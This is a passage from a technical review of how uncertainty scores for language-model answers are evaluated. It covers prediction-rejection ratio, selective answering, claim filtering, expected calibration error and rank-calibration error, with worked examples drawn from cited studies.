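Ambiguous questions cause a different problem. A model that should ask for clarification may instead guess the same meaning every time, which makes a wrong response look certain. When Goloburda and colleagues mixed ambiguous questions with questions that have one right answer, every method again did worse than on the latter alone. Eccentricity fell to 0.397 and the degree score to 0.372. They also cite Tomov and colleagues, who found that uncertainty methods can become almost useless when the uncertainty lies in the question rather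 than in the model's knowledge.

### Does predicting errors amount to measuring uncertainty?

Researchers disagree about what these failures mean. An uncertainty of zero for a repeated false answer is a failure if the score is supposed to predict errors, but it is the right value if the score is supposed to measure the spread of the model's answers.

The best argument for judging scores by factuality is how they are used. Wang and Zhang define the aim of uncertainty estimation as a score that reflects how likely an output is to be correct, and the uses they list, such as declining to answer, checking another source or passing the question to a stronger model, all depend on correctness. Learning that the model would have written the same thing ten times doesn't help somebody who acts on a false biography. Other researchers can also check factuality. Uncertainty has no agreed definition, so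 without that check a method's inventor could excuse any poor result by saying that the score measures something else.

The opposing argument is that the same error rate can have different causes, and a correlation with factuality doesn't distinguish them. Agnimo and colleagues treat uncertainty as a property of the probabilities a model gives to all its possible answers. They state that their evaluation relates scores to the quality of the observed answers and doesn't estimate this property independently. The cause matters because it determines what to do next. As Goloburda and colleagues point out, missing knowledge calls for looking up the answer or declining to give one, and an ambiguous question calls for a clarifying question. If several answers are right, the model can give any of them. A score that predicts errors well on a particular mix of questions may do so by tracking topic or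 length, and there is no reason to expect it to work on a different mix.

The rankings barely agreed across tasks, which suggests that correlation with factuality doesn't mainly show how well a method measures uncertainty. If it did, a method that did well on one task should usually do well on others. But even a perfect measure of spread would do badly on tasks where spread correlates poorly with error, so the disagreement isn't conclusive. Wang and Zhang similarly caution that a poor result on benchmarks adapted from ordinary question answering, including those they used, may come from a mismatch between the benchmark and what the method is meant to estimate.

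If the goal is to predict errors, methods that compare sampled answers also have to beat answer length, popularity and the model's stated confidence on the task in question. On RAGTruth, answer length predicted errors better than these methods did.

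## Does a high correlation make a score useful?

A correlation coefficient summarizes how well a score orders a whole set of prompts. People who use the score have narrower aims, such as withholding the least reliable answers, removing doubtful claims from an answer, or telling a reader how likely the answer is to be right. Each aim depends on something the coefficient doesn't measure.

### Declining to answer

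If a system declines to answer when its uncertainty score is high, the score is useful to the extent that the remaining answers are better. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues pointed out in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2025) that a rank correlation reveals little about this gain. They use the prediction-rejection ratio instead.

To compute it, reject the answers one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and record the average quality of those that remain. Then compare the area under this curve with the areas for rejecting answers at random and for an oracle that always rejects the worst remaining answer:

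$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{score}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

The best possible value is 1, random rejection gets 0, and anything worse than random is negative. The ratio works with graded labels, so it needs no cut-off between right and wrong answers.

The table applies it to the six invented prompts from the Pearson example. Score X is the original score (Pearson coefficient −0.91), and score Y is the alternative from the bootstrap example (−0.74). Each entry is the average factuality of the remaining answers.

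| Answers kept | Score X | Score Y | Oracle | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.760 | 0.720 | 0.760 | 0.700 |
| 4 | 0.788 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.850 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.700 |
| Average | 0.808 | 0.783 | 0.814 | 0.700 |

With the column averages as the areas, the ratio is 0.95 for X and 0.72 for Y. X is better on both the ratio and the correlation, but a user who rejects exactly two answers would do slightly better with Y.

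Two scores can have the same correlation with factuality but rank the answers very differently. Suppose 20 answers have factuality labels of 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1.00. Both scores rate the ten worse answers as more uncertain than the ten better ones. One sorts the worse half correctly and reverses the order of the better half, while the other does the opposite. If the scores are evenly spaced, their correlations with factuality are identical.

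| Measure | Sorts the worse half | Sorts the better half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pearson and Spearman | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Average factuality after rejecting 10% | 0.575 | 0.531 |
| Prediction-rejection ratio | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| The same ratio, for rejecting up to 10% | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The average before any rejection is 0.525, so when a user rejects 10% of the answers, the score that sorts the worse half raises the average nine times as much as the other score does. The full prediction-rejection ratio is higher for the other score, because much of its curve covers cases where only a few answers remain. Anyone who knows roughly what fraction of answers they will reject should compare scores at that rate.

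Vashurin and colleagues found that the ratio also depends on the kind of output. They tested two models on question answering, translation and summarization. The ratio for sequence probability was 0.71 on outputs of one or two characters and 0.26 on the longest, which had over 210 characters. For the degree score with entailment, the ratio was nearly the same on both groups, at 0.64 and 0.63. Short and long outputs mostly came from different tasks, so length may not be the only cause.

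### What LUQ gained from rejecting answers

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested selective answering on biographies by having five models decline the prompts with the highest LUQ scores, up to 15% of the total. The last column below is calculated from the two averages before it.

| Model | Pearson coefficient | Factuality, all answers | Factuality after rejecting 15% | Factuality of the rejected answers |
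| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | −0.85 | 43.2% | 49.5% | about 8% |
| Tulu-2-70B | −0.78 | 47.2% | 53.3% | about 13% |
| Yi-34B | −0.74 | 55.7% | 62.9% | about 15% |
| Vicuna-33B | −0.72 | 42.5% | 47.5% | about 14% |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.71 | 68.3% | 75.0% | about 30% |

LUQ clearly found bad biographies, but a stronger correlation didn't always mean a larger gain. GPT-3.5 has the weakest correlation of the five models and gained 6.7 percentage points, slightly more than Gemini's 6.3. Gemini couldn't have gained much more, because its average would have risen only to 50.8% even if every rejected biography had been entirely false. The study reports this test only for LUQ, so it doesn't show whether a method with a weaker correlation would have produced smaller gains.

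A working system also needs a threshold for rejecting answers. Adding 0.3 to every score leaves both correlation coefficients unchanged, but a system with a fixed threshold would then reject far more answers. The average LUQ score was 0.26 for GPT-3.5 and 0.62 for Gemini, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that no single threshold suits all models. They advise collecting questions that resemble real use and setting a threshold for each model and task.

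Choosing between models is harder still, because it requires scores that are comparable across models. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues had three models answer each prompt and kept the answer from the model with the lowest uncertainty score. With Tulu, Gemini and Vicuna, selection by LUQ reached a factuality of 52.8% and selection by SelfCheckGPT reached 49.3%, compared with 47.2% for Tulu alone. Selection by eccentricity reached only about 43%, which is worse than using Tulu for every prompt.

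Combining GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Yi raised factuality from 72.1% to 76.6%, but some or all of this gain may come from replacing refusals. The experiment uses the penalized scores, so the selection rule replaces GPT-4's refusals with another model's answer. If GPT-4 refused about 13% of the prompts, as it did in the main experiment, simply using GPT-3.5 whenever GPT-4 declines would produce the same gain, as long as GPT-3.5's answers to those prompts were about 34% factual. That seems achievable, since even the GPT-3.5 biographies that LUQ rejected were about 30% factual.

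### Removing doubtful claims

A system can remove the claims with the lowest confidence scores and have a language model rewrite the rest, instead of withholding the whole answer. This requires a score that separates right claims from wrong ones, and a correlation over whole answers doesn't test whether a score can do this.

Bouchard and colleagues removed claims with confidence scores below cutoffs from the 10th to the 90th percentile and measured the accuracy of the remaining claims. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, dropping the less confident half of the claims raised the share of correct claims from 0.72 to about 0.90. Filtering improved accuracy for all five models on both datasets. Claim-response entailment generally gave the largest gains and question-based scores the smallest, although a question-based score had correlated better with whole-answer factuality on the science and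 geography prompts.

The filter removed more true claims than false ones. Of every 100 claims, about 72 were true to begin with. The filter kept 50, of which about 45 were true, so it removed roughly 27 true claims and 23 false ones. About 5 of the 50 claims it kept were false.

Filtering probably also favors vague claims. Any sampled answer that supports "Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969" also supports "Collins was the Command Module Pilot". If the classifier is accurate, the general claim has at least as much support as the specific one, so the filter will tend to remove the specific claim first.

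Bouchard and colleagues also warn that deleting doubtful claims makes an answer seem more confident and hides the model's uncertainty, whereas flagging them would reveal it. Their software therefore returns the original answer along with the filtered one, a score for every claim, and a record of which claims it kept.

They also tested whether a cutoff chosen on one dataset works on the other, using Llama 4's answers. They measured this with an F1 score, which combines the share of accepted claims that are correct with the share of correct claims that are accepted. For claim-response entailment on biographies, F1 was 0.840 with a cutoff chosen on biographies and 0.812 with one chosen on science and geography. The transferred cutoff did no better than accepting every claim, which would give an F1 of about 0.81 because about 69% of the biography claims were correct. They nevertheless conclude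 that cutoffs transfer with minimal loss.

### Telling a user how likely a claim is to be right

A reader who sees "80% confident" will expect about four in five such claims to be true. A confidence score with this property is calibrated. The expected calibration error measures how far a score $C$ departs from it:

$$\text{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,P(\text{right} \mid C) - C\,\big|$$

Researchers estimate calibration error by grouping claims with similar scores. They find the gap between each group's average score and the fraction of its claims that are correct, then average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose 60 claims have a confidence of 0.9 and 48 of them are correct, while 40 claims have a confidence of 0.5 and 24 are correct. Both gaps are 0.1, so the calibration error is 0.1.

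Dividing all the scores by ten would leave the correlation, the AUROC and the effect of filtering unchanged, but the calibration error would rise to 0.65. Giving every claim a score of 0.72 would reduce the calibration error to zero, because 72 of the 100 claims are right, but the scores would be useless for finding the wrong ones.

Bouchard and colleagues found examples of the first problem. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies. PageRank, which search engines use to rank web pages, is another measure of a claim's centrality in the graph of claims and answers. It is the share of time a random walk spends at the claim as it follows the graph's lines, with occasional jumps.

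| Score | AUROC for claims | Calibration error for claims | Pearson coefficient for whole answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness centrality | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Claim-response, entailment | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| PageRank | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Betweenness centrality | 0.72 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| Questions about claims, semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.56 |

PageRank separates right from wrong claims almost as well as the best scores, but its values can't be read as probabilities. They sum to one across a graph, and a typical graph here had about 66 claims plus the answers, so the average value is only slightly above 0.01. Since 72% of the claims are correct, a calibration error of 0.71 is expected. Betweenness has the same calibration error and a reasonable AUROC for claims, but its average doesn't indicate how factual the whole answer is. Semantic entropy from questions is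 fairly well calibrated but poor at finding errors.

Even the better scores are only moderately calibrated. Most claim-level scores had an error of at least 0.1.

Vashurin and colleagues use labeled answers to convert raw uncertainty scores into estimates of quality in two ways. One divides the labeled answers into groups by uncertainty and reports each group's average quality, which can change the order of the answers. The other fits a curve that can only fall as uncertainty rises, so it keeps the order. For almost all the uncertainty methods they tested, both conversions came closer to the measured quality than rescaling the scores to lie between 0 and 1. For example, if labeled biographies with a LUQ score near 0.3 had an average factuality of 0.68, the system could report 0.68 for a new biography with that score. The conversion would need checking whenever the model or the kind of question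 changed.

### Rank-calibration error

Calibration error doesn't apply to raw scores such as semantic entropy, which can exceed 1. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, proposed the rank-calibration error, which works with any scale and with graded labels. They ask only that average quality should fall as uncertainty rises. Let $U$ be the uncertainty score, $U'$ the score of another randomly drawn answer, and $g(u)$ the average quality of answers whose score is $u$. Then

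$$\text{RCE} = \mathbb{E}_U\,\big|\,P\big(g(U') \ge g(U)\big) - P(U' \le U)\,\big|$$

To estimate this error, they sort the answers by uncertainty into groups of equal size. For each group, they compare the share of other groups with lower uncertainty to the share with higher quality. If prompts A to F were groups with those average values, one of the other five groups would have lower uncertainty than B but two would have higher factuality, a gap of 0.2. C, D and E have the same gap, while A and F have none, so the average gap, and so the error, is 0.8/6, or about 0.13.

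A score can have a low value on one calibration error and a high value on the other. Huang and colleagues prove that, with right-or-wrong labels, the two errors can take any combination of values above 0 and up to 0.5. Rescaling the scores with a curve that preserves their order reduces the ordinary calibration error but does not change the rank version.

A low rank-calibration error doesn't imply a strong correlation either. If average factuality fell steadily from 0.71 in the most certain group to 0.70 in the least certain, the error would be zero, but the score would be almost useless for rejecting answers. The error is better for detecting a relationship that changes direction, such as when the least uncertain answers are less factual than slightly more uncertain ones.

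A score's measured performance also depends on how answer quality is labeled. For Llama-2-7b-chat on the question set SQuAD, at a temperature of 1, the degree score had a rank-calibration error of 0.07 when quality was measured by embedding similarity to the reference, and 0.29 when it was measured by METEOR, which is based on word matching.

### When correlation is the right summary

Correlation suits a user who has graded labels and no fixed threshold, and who cares about the order of all the answers. An editorial team might check 500 machine-written biographies, starting with the most uncertain, without knowing how many it will have time for. The team could reasonably use the Spearman coefficient to choose a score, because it averages AUROCs over every possible cut-off between good and bad answers. Correlation also suits researchers developing a method before anyone has decided how to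 use it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, treated LUQ's calibration as a separate problem.

If the editorial team can check exactly 50 biographies, it should choose the score whose 50 most uncertain biographies contain the most errors, even if another score has a higher correlation.
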